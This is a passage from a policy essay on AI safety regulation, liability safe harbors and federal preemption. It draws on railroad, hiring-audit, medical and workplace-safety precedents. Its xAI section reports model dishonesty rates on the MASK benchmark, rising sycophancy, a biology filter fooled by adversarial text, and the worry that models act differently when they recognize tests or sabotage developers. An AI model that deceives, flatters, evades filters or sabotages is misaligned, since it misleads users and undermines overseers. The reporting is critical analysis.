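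Ellig and McLaughlin nevertheless attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate to the Staggers Act of 1980, which removed most controls on railroad prices and made it easier for railroads to drop unprofitable services. Railroads could then afford to maintain their track and had more reason to. They also consolidated routes and did less of the dangerous work of switching cars between trains.

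Ellig and McLaughlin suggest that safety rules achieved little after 1980 partly because many of them prescribe designs, which shifts attention from preventing accidents to complying with the design. They present this only as a possible explanation. Their data don't test it, because they measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "shall", which doesn't show whether a rule prescribes a design or an outcome. Much else changed after 1980, including the equipment. Both work at the Mercatus Center, an institute that generally favors deregulation, which is a reason for caution about the parts of their account that go beyond the data.

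One of their findings is more favorable to minimums. Before 1980, price controls weakened railroads' own reasons to operate safely, and safety regulation seems to have partly compensated. If the same holds for AI, a minimum should help most with catastrophic risks, which developers have weak commercial reasons to prevent.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, offers one of the longest records of how AI deployers respond to a specific legal duty. Employers that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in screening applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

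The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group it selects most often. If the software advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep using the software. (It might have to explain that ratio in a discrimination lawsuit.)

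Software that chose applicants at random would do very well on the audit, because every group would have a ratio close to 1. The audit doesn't cover bias by age or disability, or check whether the software identifies people who would be good at the job.

If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If two equally large groups of applicants each have half their members above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of all applicants could still interview 8% of one group and 2% of the other.

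Most employers didn't even publish this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not have been breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring its duty.

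In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about such problems, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

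Neither investigation was designed to measure whether any employer did more than the law required, such as testing for age bias, so they can't show that Local Law 144 became a de facto maximum. At least one software vendor had done more before the law existed. In 2020, pymetrics, which sold screening games to employers, let researchers at Northeastern University examine its source code as well as its selection rates. Losing reviews like that to the statutory audit would be a real loss, but most employers had probably never commissioned anything comparable.

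The more obvious problem is that many companies didn't reach the minimum. The supply-chain models of deployers discussed earlier assume that companies either obey the law or leave the market, but many here did neither.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Developers also write lists for themselves. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published a risk management framework in August of that year. It allowed a model to be released only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark.

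MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying is advantageous, then asks separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. These are the scores of the models that xAI released while it had the limit:

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
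| Grok 4 (updated model card) | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | **71.9%** |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | **63%** |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version of MASK |

Two of these scores are well over the limit. xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, that the result wasn't a serious concern because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework stated the limit without this exception. Gallagher objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models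 do.

The other high score is for Grok 4 Fast when it answers without reasoning first, an option that xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) recommends for applications that need the quickest response. (Both scores for that model come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalog.)

Other models passed narrowly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the 49% score, which Gallagher mistakenly calls an honesty rate. With 1,000 questions, chance could move a score by about 3 percentage points either way, so 49% isn't reliably below 50%.

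Three scores between 46% and 49% look like bunching just under a threshold, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, so the company may have chosen a limit that its current model already met. There is also little sign that xAI neglected other problems to meet the limit. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, had no numerical limit and rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% and 23% in the two versions of Grok 4.1, but dishonesty, which did have one, got worse at the same time.

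The results for Grok 4.20 fit the worry better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model's score on MASK may have improved because it was more willing to follow instructions. The company also reports that following operators' instructions more closely had the side effect of making the model easier to misuse through malicious instructions. In an audit of this, the model cooperated with misuse 32% of the time, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. The same change may therefore have improved the score that xAI had promised to control while worsening one it had made no promise about. Some other unlisted measures improved, though, and the model became less likely to go along with users' delusions, for example.

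The biology limit has a similar weakness. The filter that screens questions to Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology, comfortably within 1 in 20. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20%. (The model itself may have refused some of the questions that got through.)

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more basic problem that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. This seems right, since a model could tell the truth on all 1,000 questions and still sabotage its developer's work when it had the chance. xAI itself noted that a model may behave differently if it can recognize a test, a problem crash testers don't have.

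xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit in the framework that it wrote in December to comply with California's law. xAI (2026) replaced that framework in June, and the new section on loss of control names no benchmark and no numerical limit. The company still uses an altered version of the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the dishonesty rates are 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That may well be a better test of honesty, but the new scores say little about whether the models improved on the old ones.

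### Principles first, rules later

The 50% limit was lax and only loosely connected to the danger, but because it was a number, outsiders could see that xAI had exceeded it. It would be much harder to show that the company had broken its newer commitment to release models only if it judges their risks acceptable. Lawmakers face the same tradeoff, since specific rules encourage checklist compliance and broad principles are hard to enforce.

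*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy models safely, and become more specific over time. It argues that the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are immature, so a regulator that wrote detailed rules now would probably get some of them wrong. The rules would also go out of date quickly and give developers little reason to invent better methods. Under a principle, the developer has to work out what safety requires, and it usually has more of the relevant expertise than the regulator.

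Because they think developers' incentives differ from the public interest, their plan also requires regulators and independent parties to watch closely how developers interpret the principles, and governments to build up expertise urgently. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and acknowledge that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

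Regulators, however, may not be able to judge adequacy either. If a rule requires a particular test, the regulator only has to establish whether the developer ran it, but enforcing a duty to test adequately means establishing how much testing would have been enough, when the developer knows far more about the model. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty. Companies that are comfortable with risk, which are the ones a minimum most needs to constrain, may also interpret a principle in their own favor.

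The American state laws adopt only part of this plan. They give developers the freedom of principles-based rules without the general duty or the close oversight, so a regulator has few grounds to object to a framework that includes everything required but is useless.

Schuett and colleagues expect the right degree of detail to vary between requirements. A detailed rule works well for incident reporting, because a 72-hour deadline is easy to verify and a company that meets it has done most of what the regulator wanted. The search for unknown dangers is poorly suited to such a rule, because nobody can list in advance what the developer should find.

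For tasks of that sort, a regulator could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety cases spread in industries such as energy and transportation after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't make companies think about the safety of the whole system. A developer that reported a dishonesty rate of 49% in its safety case would also have to explain why a rate below 50% makes the model safe enough to release, and a reviewer could reject the explanation.

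Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed serious dangers because the people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated preparing it as paperwork. Safety cases need reviewers with the expertise and independence to reject a weak argument, and regulators need the same qualities to enforce principles.

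## Safe harbors: when meeting the minimum limits liability

People harmed by a product can sue the company that made it, and in the United States they can win even if the company obeyed every safety regulation. The threat of such lawsuits gives a company a reason to exceed the minimum even if customers and inspectors don't demand more and its leaders don't feel obliged to do more. A law that lets the company defend itself by showing that it met the minimum can remove that reason.

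### How American courts treat compliance

In a negligence lawsuit, the injured person must show that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If the company broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of accident, most states treat the violation as negligence in itself unless the company has a good excuse, and others treat it as evidence of negligence. A jury can count compliance with the rule in the company's favor but may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The compliance defense, the argument that meeting the regulation proves the company took enough care, is therefore usually not enough to defeat the claim by itself.

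The US Supreme Court applied this principle as early as 1892, in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, when it upheld a verdict against a railroad whose train had killed a man at a crossing in Detroit. No law required a flagman there, but the Court let the jury consider whether a careful railroad would have posted one anyway.

Courts may require more than regulators do. Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, cites rulings that nearly all the federal crash-protection standards for cars required no more than judges and juries did, and most required less. He adds that damages usually exceed the fines that safety agencies can impose. If so, a carmaker that already exceeds a new federal standard because it fears juries has no reason to cut back to that standard, unless the law also makes compliance a defense. Kahn warns that such a defense could make product safety law ineffective.

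In frontier AI too, a jury that holds a developer responsible for many deaths could award far more than the state laws' maximum fines.

### What an extra safety measure is worth to the company

Suppose a developer already meets the legal minimum. Its model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 100 units of harm, so expected harm is 10. An additional safety measure costs 3 and halves the chance, which cuts expected harm to 5. Society gains from the measure, but the company takes it only if its own costs fall:

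| Legal position | Company's expected cost without the measure | With the measure | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Yes |
| Compliance shields it fully | 0 | 3 | No |
| Compliance creates a presumption that victims overcome half the time | 5 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | No |
| It can pay at most 40 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | No |
| Victims can trace half of all accidents to it | 5 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | No |

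With a full shield, the company stops at the minimum even if the measure costs almost nothing. With a presumption, it takes this particular measure only if victims overcome the presumption more than 60% of the time. The last two rows involve no safe harbor, and liability there was already too weak to produce the extra effort.

The table assumes that the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts consider this measure reasonable, the company expects to pay 10 if it skips the measure and only 3, the cost of the measure, if it adopts it. It would then adopt the measure even if victims overcame the presumption only a third of the time. But negligence law gives the company no reason to do more than it thinks a court would require. In that sense, courts also set a minimum, though theirs is vaguer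 and can rise as knowledge improves.

### Why Shavell wanted both

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard reasons for combining regulation with liability in two 1984 articles. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, he names two advantages of liability. Companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and a court acts only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

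Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* examines how liability and regulation work together. Companies in the model differ in how dangerous they are, and the regulator can't tell which is which, so any single minimum is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell shows that a regulator should set a lower minimum if it can also rely on liability. The minimum constrains companies that the threat of lawsuits doesn't deter enough, while liability leads some of the more dangerous ones to exceed it.

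This is a respectable argument for a low minimum such as California's, but it works only if companies that comply can still be sued. If compliance ended liability, the dangerous companies would do no more than meet a minimum that the regulator had deliberately set too low for them. The three state frontier laws avoid this combination of a low minimum and no liability, because each leaves duties under other laws in place.

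### Where liability is weak for AI

Liability can't deter a company with damages it could never pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this to frontier developers and adds other reasons they may take too little care, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the chance of a government bailout. He finds that liability most needs to be supplemented for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because customers put at least some pressure on a company whose product harms them.

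Trout's remedy is to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. The insurer would have a reason to check their safety work, though he acknowledges critics' examples of insurers that encouraged box-checking or hiding information. (He works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

Harm can also be hard to trace to a particular model. If someone uses several models to plan an attack, or runs a downloaded one on a private computer, victims may never learn which model helped or whether the attacker needed it. Tracing is easier when the harm happens in a recorded conversation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their complaint relies on the messages he exchanged with ChatGPT.

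The state frontier laws don't cover that kind of harm, but courts can hold developers liable for dangers that no legislator listed, which partly remedies the neglect of those dangers. A broad safe harbor could remove that remedy too, by shielding a developer that had worked on the listed risks from lawsuits over all the others.

### Full shields, presumptions and relief from penalties

Safe harbors differ in how much they protect a company. A full shield defeats the claim once the company proves that it met the conditions. From 1996, Michigan law protected drugmakers in this way if the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug, with exceptions such as fraud on the agency. The state repealed the protection in 2023. In AI, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed something similar in June 2025 for developers whose systems professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, provided the developers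 published certain technical information. (Because her bill was federal, it would also have displaced state lawsuits.)

A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court assumes that the company took reasonable care, but the other side can present evidence that it didn't. How much this helps the company depends on how strong that evidence has to be.

Relief from penalties is narrower still. It may block or reduce a government fine, or remove punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish bad conduct. The victim can still recover the loss itself, so the company in the earlier example would still save 5 by spending 3.

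It also matters who brings the case. A presumption that applies only when an attorney general seeks a fine leaves private lawsuits alone. Most of the protections that legislators have actually enacted for AI are of this limited sort:

| Provision | What the company must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, 2025 draft | Obtain a private body's certificate of "heightened care" | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage | Dropped in January 2026 |
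| California SB 813, final version | Have an audit done to a recognized standard | The audit counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case | Enacted September 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Comply with the act, or fix a violation and follow a recognized risk framework | A presumption or a defense, against the attorney general only | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas's 2025 act | Discover a violation itself while following a recognized risk framework | A defense against state penalties | Enacted |
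| EU harmonised standards | Follow an officially listed standard | Presumption of compliance with the AI Act | Not yet available for frontier models |
| EU Code of Practice | Sign the Code and adhere to it | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | Available since 2025 |

### What happened to California's SB 813

California came closest to offering AI developers real protection from lawsuits. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, SB 813 contained an affirmative defense against some civil claims, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". By May this had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption would have applied if, at the time of the injury, the model or application was certified by a private organization approved by the state attorney general.

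In return, the developer would have had to show heightened care, which is more than negligence law normally requires. Certifiers would have had to plan for risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. The protection would have been fairly weak, since the victim could have overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

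The certifiers were a possible weakness because developers could have looked for the least demanding one, and the attorney general had no power to modify a certifier's plan. The attorney general could, under the draft, revoke a certifier's approval if its methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm. This would have given certifiers some reason to be strict, although they might have found it hard to turn away one of only a few large customers.

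The bill stalled in committee in May 2025. McNerney removed the presumption in January 2026, as shown by the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In July the bill still contained two levels of standard, one for minimum compliance and a voluntary "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The bill no longer contained either level when Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

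The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent verification organizations, which are auditors with expertise in AI risk. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is essentially the ordinary American rule on compliance, so the enacted text lacks the protection in earlier drafts.

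The law could still influence how much companies do. An unfavorable audit is also evidence, and a developer that ignored an auditor's warning would look worse in court than one that was never audited. Some developers may therefore avoid voluntary audits or choose narrow ones. The audit the law defines is already fairly narrow. It examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so passing it would mostly show that the company had met the minimum.

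### State rewards for following NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It describes how an organization can assign responsibility for AI risks, then identify, measure and manage them. The framework doesn't set a required level of safety for AI systems. Two states wrote laws that rewarded companies for following it.

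Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. *SB 189* (Rice, 2026) describes the act's two protections for companies. A company that complied with the act's specific requirements, such as yearly impact assessments for deployers, was presumed to have used reasonable care. A company that broke the law had a defense if it found and fixed the violation and followed NIST's framework or another recognized one. Both protections applied only against the attorney general, and the insurance publisher IRMI notes that the act did not change other claims or defenses.

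These protections never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027 and has neither the presumption nor the NIST defense. It also has no duty of care, so a presumption of care would serve no purpose. Companies instead get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

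The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed any framework, so the presumption is unlikely to encourage anyone to do more. The act separately protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. The drafting is awkward, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also reads it this narrowly.

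The Texas reward is small because the underlying liability is small. Most of the act's prohibitions, such as the one on developing a system to incite self-harm, require bad intent, and the largest penalty for a single violation that a company can't cure is $200,000. A company that saw a 5% yearly chance of such a penalty would save at most $10,000 a year on average by qualifying for the defense, which wouldn't pay for much risk management. The act creates no private right to sue, and its defenses apply to state penalties, so people could still bring ordinary negligence claims. These provisions therefore seem unlikely to turn NIST's framework into a de facto maximum, or to persuade many companies to adopt it.

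### The European presumption and the Code of Practice

In the EU, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, Article 40 of the AI Act requires regulators to presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The article, reproduced in DATUREX's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, applies to both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

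A presumption of conformity could encourage companies to do no more than the standard requires. A developer might know a better way to test for dangerous behavior, but the standard's method would be legally safer, and using both would cost more. This remains hypothetical for frontier models. The European Commission says that the standards being prepared focus on high-risk systems, and that only harmonised standards carry the presumption.

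The Code of Practice has a weaker effect. The European Commission accepts it as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. That may be valuable to a company facing the Act's large fines. The Code thus resembles a safe harbor that draws companies into a voluntary scheme considerably more detailed than the Act, but it doesn't guarantee that regulators will be satisfied. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can leave at any time, and the Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

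Neither instrument decides whether a victim gets compensation. A new EU directive on product liability covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. Member states must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. Like American law, it gives more weight to violating a safety requirement than to complying with one. A court must presume a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Compliance is a complete defense only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

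### What companies did when the law offered protection

No AI safe harbor has operated long enough to study, so the evidence comes from hospitals and doctors. It gives some support to the worry that companies do what earns protection and neglect the rest, but less to the prediction that those above a legal standard will drop to it.

Many American states require organizations to tell people when their personal data has leaked, but exempt data that was encrypted. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied hospitals that adopted encryption. They found that publicized data losses did not fall, and that losses from internal fraud and missing computer equipment rose. Publicized losses should have fallen even if security had stayed the same, because hospitals often don't have to disclose a loss of encrypted data.

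Encryption does little to stop an employee who has legitimate access, and staff may be less careful with a laptop if they think its contents are safe. But hospitals that expected breaches may also have been the most likely to buy encryption, and hospitals were handling more digital records anyway. The study is good evidence that a rewarded measure can fail to deliver the expected safety, but weaker evidence that the exemption itself made hospitals careless.

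Malpractice law provides a more direct test of whether care retreats to the legal minimum. Some American states used to judge doctors by how others in their area practiced, then switched to a national standard. The switch raised the legal standard where care had been worse than the national norm and arguably lowered it where care had been better. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found signs that care improved where the standard rose, but no evidence that it got worse where the standard fell.

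In an earlier study, published in 2013, Frakes found that the switch to a national standard closed 30% to 50% of the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and tests. Doctors apparently did adjust their choice of treatments toward what the law expected, but those giving better care than it required didn't start giving worse care.

These results count against the simplest version of the objection, but doctors and AI developers have different incentives. Insurers often pay for the extra care a doctor provides, and professional pride and concern for a patient in the room don't depend on the legal standard. A developer pays for its own testing and loses sales if it delays a release. Doctors in the states with a relaxed standard also remained liable for falling below it, so the study offers little evidence of how they would act with a full shield.

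Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is closer to what supporters of AI safe harbors want. A company that maintains a written security program in line with a recognized framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity, gets a complete defense to claims that poor security caused a data breach. The scheme is voluntary and, by its own terms, doesn't create a minimum standard. Several states have passed similar laws, though Connecticut's removes only punitive damages.

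There seems to be little or no published research on whether Ohio companies improved their security in response. Such research would be hard to do, because companies don't register for the protection and may invoke it only after a breach leads to a lawsuit. Growth in the number of companies with written programs wouldn't show that security had improved, since a company could write one without preventing any breaches.

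### When a safe harbor draws companies upward

Supporters see safe harbors as a way to achieve more safety than legislators could require. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed that private bodies certify frontier developers that opt in, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection would give developers a financial reason to join, and experts could raise the certification standards faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

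The earlier example shows when this could work. Add a second safety measure that also costs 3 and, on top of the first, cuts expected harm from 5 to 1. Suppose a voluntary scheme requires only the first measure and gives its members a full shield. Each company chooses whatever costs it least:

| The most the company can pay | Without the safe harbor | With it | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
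| 20 | Takes neither measure | Doesn't join | Stays at 10 |
| 40 | Takes neither measure | Joins and takes the first | Falls from 10 to 5 |
| 100 | Takes both measures | Joins and takes only the first | Rises from 1 to 5 |

The middle company expects to pay damages of 4. The first measure alone would save it only 2, less than the measure costs, but joining the scheme saves it the full 4. It therefore joins and takes a measure that liability alone would not have led it to take. The largest company was already taking both measures because it could pay for all the harm. It now cuts back to what the scheme requires, so for that company the scheme has become a de facto maximum.

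If a stricter scheme requires members to take both measures, the largest company still joins, because membership costs 6 and staying out costs 7. Expected harm stays at 1. But the middle company now prefers to stay out and risk damages of 4. A scheme strict enough to avoid lowering the leaders' standards may therefore be too expensive for the companies whose standards it was supposed to raise.

A safe harbor is therefore most useful where the threat of liability worries a company but is too weak to make it act. In frontier AI, this might apply to a disaster whose damages would far exceed the developer's assets, or one that victims would struggle to trace to its source. It seems to apply less to everyday harms from chatbots, because large developers can afford to compensate victims and the harms often leave a written record. Shielding developers from liability for those harms would probably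 reduce safety overall.

The scheme also has to require more than its members would do anyway, and someone other than the developer has to check that they comply. A certificate for publishing a safety framework would not meet the first condition, since the leading developers already publish one. NIST's framework may not meet the second, because it sets no level of safety that an outsider could check. A scheme whose requirements don't keep up with the technology would eventually protect companies that do very little.

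Legislators can also limit the protection they offer. A presumption leaves companies some incentive to do more than the scheme requires, and protection from punitive damages alone leaves most of that incentive in place. Legislators could restrict protection to the risks the certifier examined. A developer with a certificate for its defenses against bioweapons misuse would then have no protection in a lawsuit over a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions.

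## Preemption: when the law forbids demanding more

Congress can decide how much state law a federal rule displaces. A federal floor stops states from accepting less than the federal level but lets them require more. A federal ceiling stops them from requiring more as well, so for state governments the minimum is also a maximum.

Preemption binds governments and courts, not companies, but it can reduce safety even if no voluntary effort disappears. Suppose again that developers A, B and C would spend 2, 5 and 9 units on safety if no law applied. A state law that requires 6 brings them to 6, 6 and 9. If Congress then caps the requirement at 4, A drops to 4 and B to 5, while C stays at 9. Average spending falls from 7 to 6, and the lowest from 6 to 4. A and B cut only the work that the state had forced them to do, so this is not crowding out.

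C might also cut back if it had been doing some of its work to persuade states that they didn't need stricter laws or to look careful to a future jury.

### Three cases about where the line falls

In 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. Federal rules required carmakers to put airbags or other automatic protection in only some of their 1987 cars. Under the statute behind those rules, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", which seemed to allow her lawsuit.

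The US Supreme Court nevertheless barred it by five votes to four in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the clause preserves lawsuits that seek more safety than a federal minimum. But the Department of Transportation hadn't intended its rule as a minimum. It wanted carmakers to introduce a mix of devices gradually, which would lower costs, show which devices worked best and avoid a public backlash. A jury that required airbags in all such cars would have frustrated that plan. The four dissenters thought the rule was a minimum.

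The case is a warning to anyone drafting an AI law that even if Congress explicitly preserves lawsuits, a court might still block some of them if the regulator has presented its standard as a deliberate balance between safety and innovation.

Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the antinausea drug Phenergan by a method that let it enter an artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, which warned of gangrene but not specifically about that method. A Vermont jury held the manufacturer liable. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) because FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen its warning without waiting for approval, and nothing showed that the agency would have rejected the change.

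The FDA declared in 2006 that such lawsuits interfered with its work. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court gave this little weight, partly because the agency had reversed its longstanding position without a reasoned explanation. Justice Breyer's concurrence adds that state lawsuits will sometimes help the FDA discover hazards it didn't know about.

A different statute governs medical devices and bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a heart catheter that burst inside a patient. Eight of the nine justices held that a jury's view of what a careful manufacturer would have done counts as a state requirement, so the patient and his wife couldn't sue over the approved design.

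| Case | What federal regulators had done | Could the company have done more on its own? | Could a jury hold it liable for not doing so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geier* | Required automatic protection in some cars | Yes | No |
| *Wyeth* | Approved the drug's label | Yes | Yes |
| *Riegel* | Approved the catheter's design and label | Only with the FDA's permission | No |

*Riegel* is the only one of these cases in which the law restricted the company itself, and that restriction came from the approval rules, which are separate from preemption. Once the FDA approves such a device, the manufacturer needs permission for any change that affects safety. A federal law that approved particular versions of AI models could cause the same problem, since developers often adjust safeguards after release.

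*Riegel* also shows what Congress required in return for preemption. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for full approval. Most devices reached the market by a quicker route, which required only that they be substantially equivalent to an older device. The Court had earlier refused to block lawsuits over a device cleared that way. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices by the quicker route and gave 32 full approval. If Congress barred stricter state AI laws in return for published safety frameworks alone, developers would get similar protection from state requirements without any comparable review of their models.

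### Why a ceiling needs a different justification

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors and ceilings look symmetrical but work differently. A floor lets state regulators and courts demand more, and they have different incentives and ways of gathering information. A ceiling makes one institution's decision at one moment final. Buzbee thinks this is risky because regulators often act slowly, rely on outdated information or come under the influence of the companies they regulate. Buzbee (2009) notes that ceilings have been far less common than floors.

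The difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling seems especially important for AI, where a technical standard may be out of date within a year. If a floor turns out to be too low, a state can require more without waiting for Congress, but a ceiling that is too low stays in place until Congress or a federal agency raises it. This argument for floors is weaker for someone who mainly fears excessive regulation, because states can't lower a federal floor that is too high.

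Supporters of a single national rule reply that companies can plan better when they know what the law will be. In *Geier*, the Court acknowledged that multiple standards can create conflict, cost and occasionally danger. But it said Congress had accepted some inconsistency so that juries could enforce safety standards and compensate victims.

Supporters of a single national rule can also argue that when one state requires more testing of a frontier model, it affects users everywhere, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for that state. Requiring more shade for farmworkers, by contrast, mostly affects the state's own farms. The strictest large state can therefore set the AI rule for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. This is a reasonable argument for making the decision nationally, but it doesn't show that the national rule should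 be weak.

### Do states use the freedom to demand more?

Under a 1970 federal workplace safety law, states can run their own programs if these are "at least as effective" as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA). The Congressional Research Service's *OSHA State Plans* (2017) counted 21 states, plus Puerto Rico, with programs that covered all employers. States without an approved program can't set standards on matters OSHA already regulates, as the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, explains. California has an approved program and can require more than the federal standard, but Texas has none, so the federal minimum is also the maximum there.

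Most states with programs have used this freedom sparingly. Morantz notes in *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* that the rules differ little from state to state. Indiana adopted OSHA's standards without major changes and Iowa made a few additions, according to Workplace Fairness, a site that explains employment law. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, cites California and Washington, the usual examples of states that go further.

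Heat is the clearest case of states acting first. California requires employers to give outdoor workers cool water and access to shade. OSHA has no heat standard and relies on employers' general duty to prevent serious hazards. The Network for Public Health Law's *Statewide Laws to Protect Workers from Extreme Heat* (2025) calls that duty fairly vague and says it hasn't led to widespread adoption of the protections workers need. OSHA proposed a specific standard in August 2024, but a regulatory freeze halted it in January 2025. Certainty Software, which sells inspection software, counted six state programs with enforceable heat standards in 2026.

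If OSHA's general duty had displaced state rules on heat, workers in those six states would have lost specific protections and gained nothing. The example is also some evidence that companies won't do enough voluntarily if the law states only a broad principle.

States can also match the federal rules on paper but enforce them less strictly. Morantz compared state and federal inspections of large construction companies from 1987 to 1993. State inspectors visited more often but cited fewer than half as many serious violations per visit, and collected average fines of $20 per worker, compared with $71 for federal inspectors. State fines were still lower when she compared companies with similar violations.

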